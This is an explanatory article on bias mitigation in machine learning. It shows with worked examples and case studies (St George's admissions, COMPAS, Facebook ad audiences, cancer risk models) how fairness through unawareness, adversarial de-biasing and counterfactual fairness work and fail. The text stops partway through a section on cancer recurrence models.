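# Fairness through unawareness, adversarial de-biasing and counterfactual fairness: how three bias mitigation techniques work and when they fail

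## What do these techniques try to prevent, and how is success measured?

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research on how automated decisions treat different groups of people. Employers, banks, hospitals and courts use statistical models to score applicants, borrowers, patients and defendants, and someone with a bad score can be denied a job, a loan or bail. Developers build most of these models with machine learning, in which a computer adjusts the model until its outputs fit a large set of past cases, called the training data. Researchers call a characteristic on which decisions should not discriminate, such as race or sex, a sensitive attribute, and lawyers call it a protected attribute. Fairness through unawareness, adversarial de-biasing and counterfactual fairness are three of the best-known methods for keeping a model from disadvantaging a group.

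### How a model comes to disadvantage a group

The mechanism is older than modern machine learning. At St George's Hospital Medical School in London, a staff member named Franglen wrote a program to do the first screening of applicants. Franglen studied how admissions staff chose whom to interview and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's grades. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. Two senior lecturers reported it to the Commission for Racial Equality in 1986, and the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin, according to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The school accepted the findings and revised its procedures, according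 to a minister's statement to Parliament recorded in Hansard's *St Georges Medical School* (1988).

The program copied the panel's bias and added none of its own. The copying was hard to notice because the panel's grades were also the standard the program had to meet, so a close match looked like success. Barocas (2019) similarly argues in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that a model trained on tainted examples seems to perform well on the usual tests because those examples serve as the ground truth.

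The application form at St George's had no question about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Such inputs are proxies, meaning that the sensitive attribute can be partly inferred from them, alone or in combination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) notes that a first name on a CV or a browsing history can reveal gender.

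A developer could drop the panel's opinions and predict what people went on to do. This helps only if the records are accurate. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so a model that predicts arrests will overstate crime in heavily policed neighbourhoods. Doctors miss more illness in patients who get poor care. Researchers call the recorded outcome a label, and label bias is error in labels that differs between groups. Even accurate records can show the effects of injustice. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) distinguishes data that pass on the prejudices of earlier decision makers from data that reflect biases in society at large. A bank may know exactly who failed to repay, but one group may have defaulted more often because prejudiced employers would not hire its members.

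Ceccon and colleagues tested which defects in the data matter most. Using five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images, they damaged the training data by controlled amounts. They deleted members of the disadvantaged group, changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and strengthened or weakened the proxies. Then they tested the resulting models on undamaged data. Deleting people did less harm than they had expected from the literature, while label bias combined with proxies did far more. This makes sense, because a model can learn to score a group lower only if the group has less favourable labels and the inputs help identify its members. The damage was artificial, though, and real label bias is unlikely to be as regular as flipping a fixed share of labels.

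Law and philosophy distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination, roughly what US law calls disparate treatment, is treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination, roughly disparate impact, is applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a group. Barocas describes disparate impact as unjustified or avoidable, so a gap in outcomes does not by itself amount to discrimination. According to *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), direct discrimination in a machine-learned system is fairly easy to detect, because an auditor can inspect the code or experiment on the system to find out whether it uses the attribute. An auditor can also measure indirect discrimination, but the measurement does not establish its cause. The St George's program is hard to classify because it used race despite having no field for it.

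### Three techniques

Fairness through unawareness means leaving the sensitive attribute out of a model's inputs, which makes the model "unaware". The method takes almost no effort, requires no data on anyone's group, and removes the plainest form of direct discrimination. Its weakness is that proxies for the attribute remain in the inputs. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call these proxies redundant encodings in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

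Adversarial de-biasing deals with the proxies during training. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) trains two models side by side. The predictor estimates the outcome, such as job performance, and the adversary estimates the sensitive attribute from the predictor's output. Each training step adjusts the predictor to make its own estimates more accurate and the adversary's less accurate. If a capable adversary ends up doing no better than guessing, the predictions contain no usable information about the attribute. Unlike unawareness, this method needs a record of each person's group for training.

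*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines fairness for the individual. A person's prediction must be the same as it would have been had they belonged to a different group, with everything that group membership causes changed accordingly. If sex affected which school someone attended, for example, the school would change too. To apply this definition, a developer therefore needs a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable arises from its causes. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the idea as changing race or gender while all other attributes stay constant, which is a different and much weaker test.

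### Four measures of success

Suppose that 300 people from group A and 300 from group B apply for jobs. If hired, 180 people from group A and 120 from group B would do well. These shares, 60% and 40%, are the groups' base rates. The table gives the results of four imaginary hiring rules, each of which meets one common standard of fairness.

| Hiring rule | Group | Hired, would do well (true positives) | Hired, would not (false positives) | Rejected, would do well (false negatives) | Rejected, would not (true negatives) |
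|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | A | 150 | 0 | 30 | 120 |
| | B | 60 | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Equalized odds | A | 135 | 30 | 45 | 90 |
| | B | 90 | 45 | 30 | 135 |
| Equality of opportunity | A | 135 | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| | B | 90 | 45 | 30 | 135 |
| Calibration | A | 160 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| | B | 80 | 20 | 40 | 160 |

In the formulas below, r is the person's group, y = 1 means the person would do well, and ŷ = 1 means the employer hires them. P(ŷ = 1 | r = A) is the probability that the employer hires someone, given that they belong to group A.

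Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(ŷ = 1 | r = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | r = B)

The first rule hires 150 of 300 people in each group, so it meets demographic parity exactly. But while the employer picked only people who would do well in group A, its choices in group B were no better than random. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity permits this, and that it forbids a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. In this example, hiring exactly the people who would do well means hiring 60% of one group and 40% of the other. Selection rates are still often the first thing to check, which requires data on applicants. St George's could point out that 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at the Westminster medical school, but those figures were of little use without the share among applicants.

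Equalized odds compares only people with the same outcome:

P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, r = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, r = B)

P(ŷ = 1 | y = 0, r = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 0, r = B)

The first line equalizes the true positive rate, the share of good workers the employer hires. The second equalizes the false positive rate, the share of unsuitable people it hires. Under the second rule, these rates are 75% and 25% in both groups, even though the employer hires 165 people from A and 135 from B. A perfect predictor always satisfies both conditions.

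Equality of opportunity requires only that good workers have the same chance of a job whichever group they come from. It doesn't limit how often the employer hires unsuitable applicants from either group. Under the third rule, the employer hires half of the unsuitable applicants in A and a quarter of those in B.

Error rates can be misleading measures of fairness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns that a group's false positive rate falls if its denominator grows. In hiring, the denominator is the number of unqualified applicants, so an employer could lower the rate for group B by attracting more clearly unqualified applicants from B and rejecting them all, without making anyone already in the pool better off.

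Calibration concerns scores, before anyone turns them into decisions. If s is the score, read as a probability of doing well, then calibration within groups requires

P(y = 1 | s, r = A) = P(y = 1 | s, r = B) = s

Under the fourth rule, every applicant has a score of 80% or 20%, and the employer hires those with 80%. Among the high scorers, 160 of 200 in group A and 80 of 100 in group B would do well. Among the low scorers, 20 of 100 in group A and 40 of 200 in group B would do well. A given score therefore means the same thing in both groups, but an applicant who would do well has an 89% chance of being hired in group A and only a 67% chance in group B.

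### Why the measures conflict

That last result is no accident of the numbers. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of those hired who would do well, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate, the share of good workers whom the employer rejects. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that simple counting ties the four together:

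FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a yes-or-no score is calibrated, meaning that its positive predictive value is the same in both groups, but the base rate p differs between them, then the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across groups. Demographic parity can also conflict with equalized odds. A group's selection rate is its true positive rate times p, plus its false positive rate times 1 − p. If the true and false positive rates are equal across groups but p differs, selection rates must differ too, unless the employer hires good and bad workers at the same rate.

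The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. A "positive" here is a prediction of reoffending, so a false positive harms the defendant. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found both sides broadly right about the figures. The recorded rate of reoffending was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white ones, and that gap meant the error rates had to differ somewhat between the groups.

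Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a more general version in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They combined calibration within groups with two conditions similar to equalized odds: people who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who lack it. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Even meeting them approximately requires data that come close to one of those two cases. The theorem also applies to human judges. Equal base rates are uncommon in the data researchers use. In a census dataset that Ceccon and colleagues examined, 31% of men and 11% of women earned more than $50,000, and all seven of their datasets had some gap in the same direction.

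### Causes, and an example to work with

The four measures use only group, outcome and prediction or score. None of them takes account of how a gap arose. For that, researchers draw a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrest records, and the core of their case needs three variables:

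race → neighbourhood → arrest record

Segregated housing explains the first arrow, and uneven policing explains the second. Neighbourhood and arrest record are both descendants of race, which means that race affects them directly or through other variables. Neighbourhood is a proxy for race, and the arrest record is a label affected by label bias. Kusner and colleagues add a latent variable, which nobody observes and an analyst must infer. It represents the social conditions and policing practices that influence where people live and whether police arrest them. Anyone who draws such a graph is making assumptions about which variables directly affect others and which do not.

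A simulation by Zhang and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. They gave its variables no everyday meaning, but it reads naturally as a population of job applicants:

- Each applicant belongs to group r = 0 or r = 1, with equal chance.
- Skill, v, follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean r and variance 1. Nobody observes it.
- A test score, u, equals v plus normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1.
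- A later performance score, w, equals v plus separate noise of the same kind.
- The outcome y is 1, a good hire, when w is above 0.

The graph is r → v, v → u and v → w → y. When hiring, the employer knows r and u and wants to predict y.

Within each group, w has mean r and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. For r = 0, the cut-off equals the mean, so the base rate of good hires is 50%. For r = 1, the cut-off is 1/1.41, or about 0.71, standard deviations below the mean. About 76% of a normal distribution lies above that point, so the base rate is about 76%. By Chouldechova's equation, a hiring rule with the same PPV and false negative rate in both groups would need a false positive rate about 3.2 times as high in group 1 as in group 0.

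The data cannot show whether the gap between 50% and 76% is itself unjust. Group 0 may have had worse schools, or members of group 1 may have chosen more often to train for this work. Or the two groups may be equally skilled, but both the test and the later performance review give every member of group 1 an undeserved extra point. In that case r, u, w and y would have exactly the same distribution as before, so no statistical test on them could show an employer whether the scores were biased in this way. Hardt and colleagues proved a similar result for their own measure and every other measure that relies only on group, outcome and prediction.

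So each technique depends on an interpretation of the gap that the data do not determine. With unawareness, the developer withholds r and accepts whatever group difference remains in the test score. With adversarial de-biasing, the developer chooses what the adversary receives. Giving it only the prediction pushes the two groups' predictions together, as if the gap should not affect the decision. Giving it y as well amounts to accepting the 50% and the 76% as a fair record of merit. Counterfactual fairness rules out any advantage that r causes, so the extra point of skill in group 1 cannot count in an applicant's favour, whether it came from better schools or from free choice.

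## Why does discrimination survive when the sensitive attribute is removed?

An unaware model has the form Ŷ = f(X), where Ŷ is the prediction and X is the person's characteristics other than the sensitive attribute A. Kusner and colleagues define an algorithm as fair through unawareness as long as protected attributes are "not explicitly used in the decision-making process". This definition restricts only the model's inputs, so a model could meet it and still reject every applicant from one group.

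Kusner and colleagues write that fairness through unawareness began as a simple baseline for comparison with better methods. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) traces the evidence against it to papers by Pedreschi and colleagues in 2008 and by Calders and Verwer in 2010. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) called the idea "fairness through blindness" and described how a company could defeat it by replacing an explicit test for group membership with an equivalent one.

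Unawareness remains appealing partly because many people object to the use of race or sex whatever the result. In *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues asked 100 American online workers which facts about a defendant were fair to use when predicting reoffending. Prior offences were acceptable to 95% of them, gender to 26% and race to 21%. Support for using race rose to 42% if it made the prediction more accurate. They proposed rating a model by the share of people who consider every one of its inputs fair, which extends the idea of unawareness from a few protected attributes to all inputs. But the respondents judged each input separately, and many of the problems with unawareness come from combinations of inputs.

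### Weak proxies add up

Some proxies are easy to spot. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a hypothetical bank whose twenty years of loan records contain nothing about skin colour. The bank's model learns that people from one postcode often default, and it gives new applicants from there lower scores. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, the model produces a racial disparity even though race is not an input. Lenders have also discriminated by neighbourhood deliberately, denying services to areas because the residents were poor or people of colour, a practice known as redlining.

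Other proxies are easy to see in the data. The census income dataset that Ceccon and colleagues used has a column for family relationship, with values that include "husband" and "wife". *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) identifies both as proxies for sex. It also shows that mutual information, a standard check, can miss a proxy. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, averaged over the whole population. By that measure, birth in the United States ranked above birth in China, India or Vietnam as an indicator of the census category "Asian-Pacific Islander". Few people in the data were born in Vietnam, so that value has little effect on the average, even though it reveals a great deal about the people it applies to.

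A developer could find and delete strong proxies like these, but weak ones are harder to deal with. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female. One visit is weak evidence of a person's gender, but a browsing history contains thousands of such clues.

Suppose the clues are independent, each follows a bell curve in both groups, and the two groups' averages on each clue differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation. With equal-sized groups, guessing someone's group from one clue is right 52% of the time. Adding up n clues multiplies the difference in averages by n but the standard deviation only by √n, so the groups' average totals are 0.1√n standard deviations apart. Guessing by which side of the midpoint a person's total falls on is right for 69% of people with 100 clues,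 84% with 400 and 94% with 1,000. Real clues overlap, so accuracy grows more slowly.

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, looked for such combinations inside working models. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Yeom and colleagues searched for partial sums that track the sensitive attribute and account for a substantial part of the variation in the predictions. They measured tracking by the squared correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. In a policing dataset with 90 inputs, the single input closest to race scored 0.73, while a combination of 58 inputs reached 0.85, so an auditor who checked the inputs one by one would have underestimated how closely they could track race.

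A model can learn to infer the sensitive attribute from other inputs without anyone designing it to. Training reduces a model's errors, and if group membership helps to predict the label, any combination of inputs that tracks the group will help too. *Classification* describes an imaginary company that predicts income from DNA. DNA reveals ancestry, and ancestry correlates with income in the United States, so the company's model would use ancestry. With many inputs, a model retrained without the attribute can end up essentially equivalent to the one that had it.

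Developers can also delete the proxies, which *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls suppression, but retraining can produce new ones. In an experiment in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), an analyst predicted income from census data without using marital status, but the resulting decision tree contained a proxy for it. When a feature was removed and the tree was retrained, it contained a different proxy, which drew on three additional features. Proxies also often carry legitimate information. Barocas and Selbst observe that withholding them tends to remove criteria of "demonstrable and justifiable relevance" to the decision. Postcode may predict default partly because of local unemployment, and a bank that drops it loses that information as well.

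### The remaining inputs absorb the missing effect

A regression with one input shows how much of a group's disadvantage a proxy can carry. Suppose that hourly wages y depend on years of education x, on group s (0 or 1) and on random error e:

y = b₀ + b₁x + b₂s + e

If b₂ is negative, employers pay members of group 1 less than equally educated members of group 0. An analyst who objects to this drops s and fits the best straight line through wages and education. The slope of that line is Cov(x, y)/Var(x), the covariance of education and wages divided by the variance of education. Substituting the true equation for y, and assuming that the error is unrelated to education, gives

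slope = b₁ + b₂ × Cov(x, s)/Var(x)

Statisticians call the second term omitted-variable bias. Collecting more data does not shrink it. It disappears only if the groups receive equal pay for equal education (b₂ = 0) or if education is uncorrelated with group.

Suppose the wage in euros is 6 + x − 4s, so each year of education adds €1 to the wage and membership of group 1 lowers it by €4. Half of all workers belong to each group. Group 0 averages 14 years of education and group 1 averages 12, with a variance of 4 within each group. Then Cov(x, s) = ¼ × (12 − 14) = −0.5. The difference between the groups adds ¼ × 2² = 1 to the variance, so Var(x) = 5. The slope becomes 1 + (−4)(−0.5)/5 = 1.4. The line passes through the overall averages of 13 years and €17, so the unaware prediction is 17 + 1.4(x − 13).

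| Education | Group | Average wage | Wage without the €4 penalty | Unaware prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0 | €16 | €16 | €12.80 |
| 10 years | 1 | €12 | €16 | €12.80 |
| 16 years | 0 | €22 | €22 | €21.20 |
| 16 years | 1 | €18 | €22 | €21.20 |

The unaware model gives equally educated people the same wage, but it adds €1.40 for each year of education when employers pay €1. Compared with a world without the penalty, someone with 10 years of education loses €3.20 and someone with 16 years loses €0.80. Group 1 bears more of the loss because it has more people with little education, but less educated members of group 0 also lose money, although the penalty never applied to them. The average gap between the groups falls from €6 to €2.80. Education accounts for €2 of that, and the other €0.80 remains from the original discrimination. An analyst who fits the equation with s and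 neutralises s afterwards avoids the distorted slope.

### Wrong labels stay wrong

The analyst in this example predicts wages accurately enough, given the inputs. If the firm treats a wage as a measure of what a worker is worth, the €4 penalty becomes label bias, and changing the inputs cannot correct the labels.

Ceccon and colleagues did not give any of their models the sensitive attribute as an input, so their experiments show how label bias affects unaware models. They measured how well the other inputs predicted this attribute using the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows the AUC and the gaps in true positive rates before and after they corrupted the disadvantaged group's favourable labels.

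| Dataset and attribute | How well the inputs reveal the attribute (AUC) | Gap in true positive rates, clean labels | Gap with 20% of labels changed | Gap with all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 1 point | 9 points | 48 points |
| Census income, sex | 0.93 | 8 points | 21 points | 55 points |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 17 points | 21 points | 15 points |
| Employment, ethnicity | 0.68 | 5 points | 5 points | 9 points |

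In the last two datasets, the changes were small enough to be chance. Deleting the strongest proxies one at a time also weakened the effect of the wrong labels on the gap. This is a benefit, but it comes from spreading the error across both groups. Suppose 100 people from each group have identical inputs and all of them would succeed, but the records wrongly show 20 failures in the disadvantaged group. A model that can tell the groups apart predicts success rates of 100% and 80%, while one that cannot tell them apart predicts 90% for everyone. The second model treats the groups equally but underestimates all 200 people. Ceccon and colleagues saw something similar in the employment data, where the advantaged group's true positive rate fell as they corrupted more of the other group's labels.

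A developer who has only the biased records would struggle to notice any of this. The model that predicts 100% and 80% is the more accurate of the two on those records, so deleting the proxies looks like a mistake.

### The same input can mean different things

Unawareness can also fail because the same input can predict different outcomes for different groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* points out that women tend to reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a risk score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk. For example, 800 men and 200 women might have the same record, but 50% of the men and 30% of the women would reoffend. A score that ignores sex gives all of them the average, 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46%, which overstates the women's risk by 16 points and understates the men's by 4. The error is larger for the women because there are fewer of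 them, so the average is closer to the men's rate. If a judge detains everyone with a score above 40%, all 200 women go to jail even though their actual risk is below that threshold.

This harm arises because the model lacks a fact it needs to interpret the record. It can occur without label bias or a proxy for sex. Kusner and colleagues use a car insurance example to show that leaving out such a fact can create unfairness where none existed.

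An insurer wants to predict the cost of accidents, Y. Aggressive drivers, whose aggressiveness U the insurer cannot observe, have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group, A = 1, prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. With X for the strength of a driver's preference for red, the causal graph is A → X ← U → Y, and the linear equations are

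X = αA + βU

Y = γU

For example, suppose α = 2, β = 1 and γ = 100, so that X = 2A + U and Y = 100U. Suppose also that each group contains half of the drivers, U has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, and Y is the cost in dollars above or below the average.

The unaware insurer regresses Y on X alone. The covariance of X and Y is 100, and the variance of X is 2² × ¼ + 1 = 2, so the slope is 50. Since X averages 1, the predicted cost is 50(X − 1). Replacing X with 2A + U gives

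- 50U − 50 for drivers in group 0
- 50U + 50 for drivers in group 1

Two equally careful drivers therefore pay prices that differ by $100 because of a preference for red cars that is unrelated to accidents. The insurer also prices risk less accurately, since it charges only $50 for each unit of aggressiveness when the true cost is $100.

If the insurer also uses race, the regression finds Ŷ = 100X − 200A, which equals 100(2A + U) − 200A = 100U. The negative weight on A cancels the part of the colour preference that comes from race, leaving only aggressiveness. Race has no effect on accidents here, but the insurer needs it to infer aggressiveness correctly from the colour of the car. This price satisfies counterfactual fairness because each driver would pay the same if they had belonged to the other group. Kusner and colleagues prove that in this graph a price based on X alone is counterfactually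 fair only if it is the same for every driver.

This result depends on the causal graph. In another example, a university predicts graduates' success, which gender affects directly through discrimination. A regression that includes gender carries that discrimination into its predictions. Including the sensitive attribute therefore doesn't automatically make a model fair either, and the insurer must have good reason to believe that the groups drive equally well.

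Reid and O'Callaghan, in *Ignorance isn't bliss*, found a similar reversal with simulated hiring data. They gave women less recorded experience than equally suitable men and trained a model to predict whom the company had hired in the past. Women made up about 34% of applicants and 27% of those the aware model selected. When Reid and O'Callaghan removed gender, women's share of those selected fell to 17% and accuracy fell from 77% to 74%. The aware model had put a negative weight on being male, which offset men's longer experience, and the unaware model had no such correction. Because they built the experience gap into the data, the experiment shows that removing gender can make outcomes worse, but not how often it does. They also note that removal improves outcomes in some cases.

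For linear models, the wage equation shows when to expect each result. Define the gap as group 1's average prediction minus group 0's. Subtracting the aware model's gap from the unaware model's gives

change in gap = −b₂ × (1 − R²)

b₂ is the weight that the aware model gives to group membership, and R² is the squared correlation between group and the other input. With several inputs, R² measures how well they jointly predict the group. In the wage example, b₂ is −4 and R² is 0.2, so the gap moves by +3.2, from −6 to −2.8. In the insurance example, b₂ is −200 and R² is 0.5, so the gap moves by +100, from 0 to 100. Removing the attribute helps a group that the aware model penalizes for membership, but it harms a group if the aware model was using membership to correct for misleading inputs. When the other inputs predict the group so well that R² is close to 1, removal barely changes the gap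 in either case.

### The job applicants without their group

In the example population, the employer knows each applicant's group r and test score u, and selects everyone whose predicted chance of being a good hire exceeds one half. *Classification* shows that this cut-off minimises the number of mistakes if wrongly hiring and wrongly rejecting someone are equally bad.

Zhang and colleagues trained an aware model on this population and obtained an output of about 0.7u + 0.7r. A logistic function turns this output into a probability, with 0 corresponding to one half, so the employer selects applicants with u above 0 in group 0 and above −1 in group 1. The bar is lower for group 1 because the test is noisy, so the best estimate of someone's skill lies between their test score and their group's average, here halfway, at (u + r)/2.

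Like performance scores, test scores have mean r and a standard deviation of about 1.41 within each group. In group 0 the cutoff is at the mean, so the employer selects 50% of the group. In group 1 the cutoff is 2 points, or 1.41 standard deviations, below the mean, so the employer selects 92%.

Without r, the employer needs one bar for everybody. At any test score, the chance of a good hire is now an average of the two groups' chances, weighted by how many people with that score belong to each group. The average reaches one half at a score of about −0.39:

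- For someone in group 0 with this score, later performance w has an expected value of −0.39/2 = −0.195. Its standard deviation, given the score, is √1.5, or about 1.22, so the chance that w is above 0 is 43.7%.
- For someone in group 1, the expected value is (−0.39 + 1)/2 = 0.305, and the chance is 59.8%.
- The ratio of group 1 to group 0 among people with score u is e^((2u − 1)/4), which is 0.64 here. So 39% of them belong to group 1 and 61% to group 0.
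- The weighted average is 0.61 × 43.7% + 0.39 × 59.8%, or 50%.

In group 0, this bar is 0.39/1.41 = 0.28 standard deviations below the mean, and 61% of applicants clear it. In group 1, it is 1.39/1.41 = 0.98 standard deviations below the mean, and 84% clear it. The error rates in the table follow from the same normal distributions, in which u and w have a correlation of 0.5 within each group.

| Model | Group | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
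|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 0 | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| | 1 | 92% | 96% | 80% |
| Unaware | 0 | 61% | 77% | 45% |
| | 1 | 84% | 90% | 65% |

Removing r narrows the gap in selection rates from 42 percentage points to 23. It also narrows the gaps in error rates, and accuracy falls only from 72.1% to 71.3%. This case is favourable to removing r, because the model that used r gave extra credit to the group that already had the higher test scores. The remaining 23-point gap comes from a single, fairly weak proxy, the test score. A random applicant from group 1 outscores a random applicant from group 0 only 69% of the time, so the test score predicts group about as well as the inputs in the COMPAS data predict race.

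If the extra point in group 1 is real skill, the unaware employer underrates group 1 applicants who score near the bar and overrates group 0 applicants who do. If the point is an undeserved bonus on both the test and the performance review, the aware employer rewards it twice, once through u and again through r. With the undeserved point subtracted from group 1's test scores, the aware employer's bar is 0 for group 0 and −2 for group 1, while the unaware employer's is −0.39 for group 0 and −1.39 for group 1. Group 0 applicants to the unaware employer therefore still have to score a full point higher to get the same job.

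## What happened when real systems left the attribute out?

In a simulation, researchers can easily run a model with the sensitive attribute and then without it, but outsiders can seldom do this with a working system. In many well-known cases, a system without the attribute treated a group badly, but there was no version with it for comparison, so we cannot tell whether removing the attribute helped, harmed or made no difference. A lawsuit against Facebook produced a rare exception.

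### Facebook's two audience tools

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool let advertisers upload a list of people, such as their customers, and find other users who resembled them. In March 2019 Facebook settled a suit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and others over discrimination in housing ads. It agreed to provide a modified tool for housing, credit and job ads, which it named Special Ad Audiences. This version ignored users' age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school and postcode, but still matched people by their behaviour online.

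Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both tools the same lists of 10,000 New York voters, whose gender and age they knew from public records. They then showed each resulting audience the same ad, which linked to Google's search page. With a list of men, more than 99% of the people who saw the ad through Lookalike Audiences were men, compared with more than 95% through Special Ad Audiences. With a list of women, the shares who were women were 96% and 91%, respectively. Age followed the same pattern.

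Facebook did not report the race of the people who saw an ad, so the researchers estimated each audience's overlap with large lists of North Carolina voters. When they started from Black voters, the Special Ad audience contained 62% of the Black voters on the large list and 12% of the white voters, compared with 61% and 16% for the Lookalike audience. In repeated tests with 20 samples of each race, the skew was slightly smaller without the demographic inputs. Most members of these audiences were not on the voter lists, so the audiences' overall racial make-up remains uncertain.

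Removing gender and age from Facebook's Special Ad audience tool changed little because users' other activity still revealed both. Sapiezynski and colleagues used the tool to build an audience from the email addresses of Facebook's own employees, then advertised jobs to it. Men made up 88% of the people who saw the ad, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers.

The change also affected only one step, and Facebook separately decided which members of an audience saw each ad. It showed ads for supermarket jobs and artificial intelligence jobs to people from the same audience, which should have been roughly balanced by gender. Women made up 72% of the people who saw the supermarket ads, and men made up 66% of those who saw the artificial intelligence ads. After a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Facebook's parent company, Meta, changed this delivery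 step for housing ads. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), the new system reduces disparities but raises advertisers' cost per person reached.

### Deleting the correlated inputs too

Facebook could have removed more inputs. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) tried this with the census income data. They deleted gender, age, marital status and race, and then every input whose correlation with any of these was above 0.35. This left education, occupation, type of employer, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours.

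A classifier trained to guess gender from these six inputs still reached an AUC of 0.80, down from 0.94 with only gender and marital status removed. It was right about 75% of the time, but always guessing "man" would have been right 68% of the time. The deletions had weakened the proxies considerably but not eliminated them.

Removing the correlated inputs did not make the income predictions reliably fairer. Cornacchia and colleagues trained seven ordinary models with and without those inputs. All seven were less accurate without them, and the highest accuracy fell from 87.0% to 83.8%. The gap between men's and women's true positive rates shrank in four models and grew in the other three.

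Cornacchia and colleagues also proposed a test for hidden bias. They took people whom a model had predicted to have low incomes, altered their details until the prediction changed, and ran the gender classifier on the altered profiles. Women's profiles usually switched to "man" far more often than men's switched to "woman". The researchers treat this as a sign of discrimination, but it is weak evidence. Far more men than women in these data have high incomes, so even a perfectly accurate model would tend to favour profiles that resemble men's. The test also changes inputs without a causal model, so it does not measure counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it.

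### Cancer risk scores

Facebook could infer gender from its vast record of users' behaviour. A medical risk score may have only half a dozen inputs, which reveal little about race, so removing race can change its predictions much more.

Doctors in the United States can use a model from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium to decide how often to screen a woman and whether she needs extra imaging. The model estimates her six-year risk of advanced breast cancer from her age, race and ethnicity, family history, past biopsies, body mass index and breast density. In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) refitted the model without race and ethnicity, using records from 931,186 women.

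Among women who had annual screening, the model refitted without race predicted 61% as many advanced cancers as Black women developed and 128% as many as Asian women developed. The original model's predictions matched the observed numbers for both groups, partly because a logistic regression that includes group membership reproduces each group's total in the data used to fit it. The refitted model's errors arose because women with the same recorded risk factors had different rates of advanced cancer depending on their race.

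These errors would affect care. The original model placed 75% of the Black women who developed advanced cancer in the intermediate or high risk categories, while the model without race placed only 48% there. For Asian women, the share rose from 6% to 17% when race was removed. The AUC fell only from 0.682 to 0.677, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have seen almost no effect from removing race.

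Without race in the model, fewer Black women who never developed advanced cancer would have faced extra screening, false alarms and biopsies. Kerlikowske and colleagues nonetheless recommend keeping it, and the version of the model available to doctors still uses race.

Results for another cancer were more mixed. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) studied 4,230 patients in Southern California who had surgery for colorectal cancer. They built models to predict whether the cancer would return within three years, so that doctors could decide how closely to monitor each patient. The table compares a model that excluded race and ethnicity with one that included them. Both flagged patients with a predicted risk above 5%.

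| Group | Recurrences missed, without race | Recurrences missed, with race | False alarms, without race | False alarms, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

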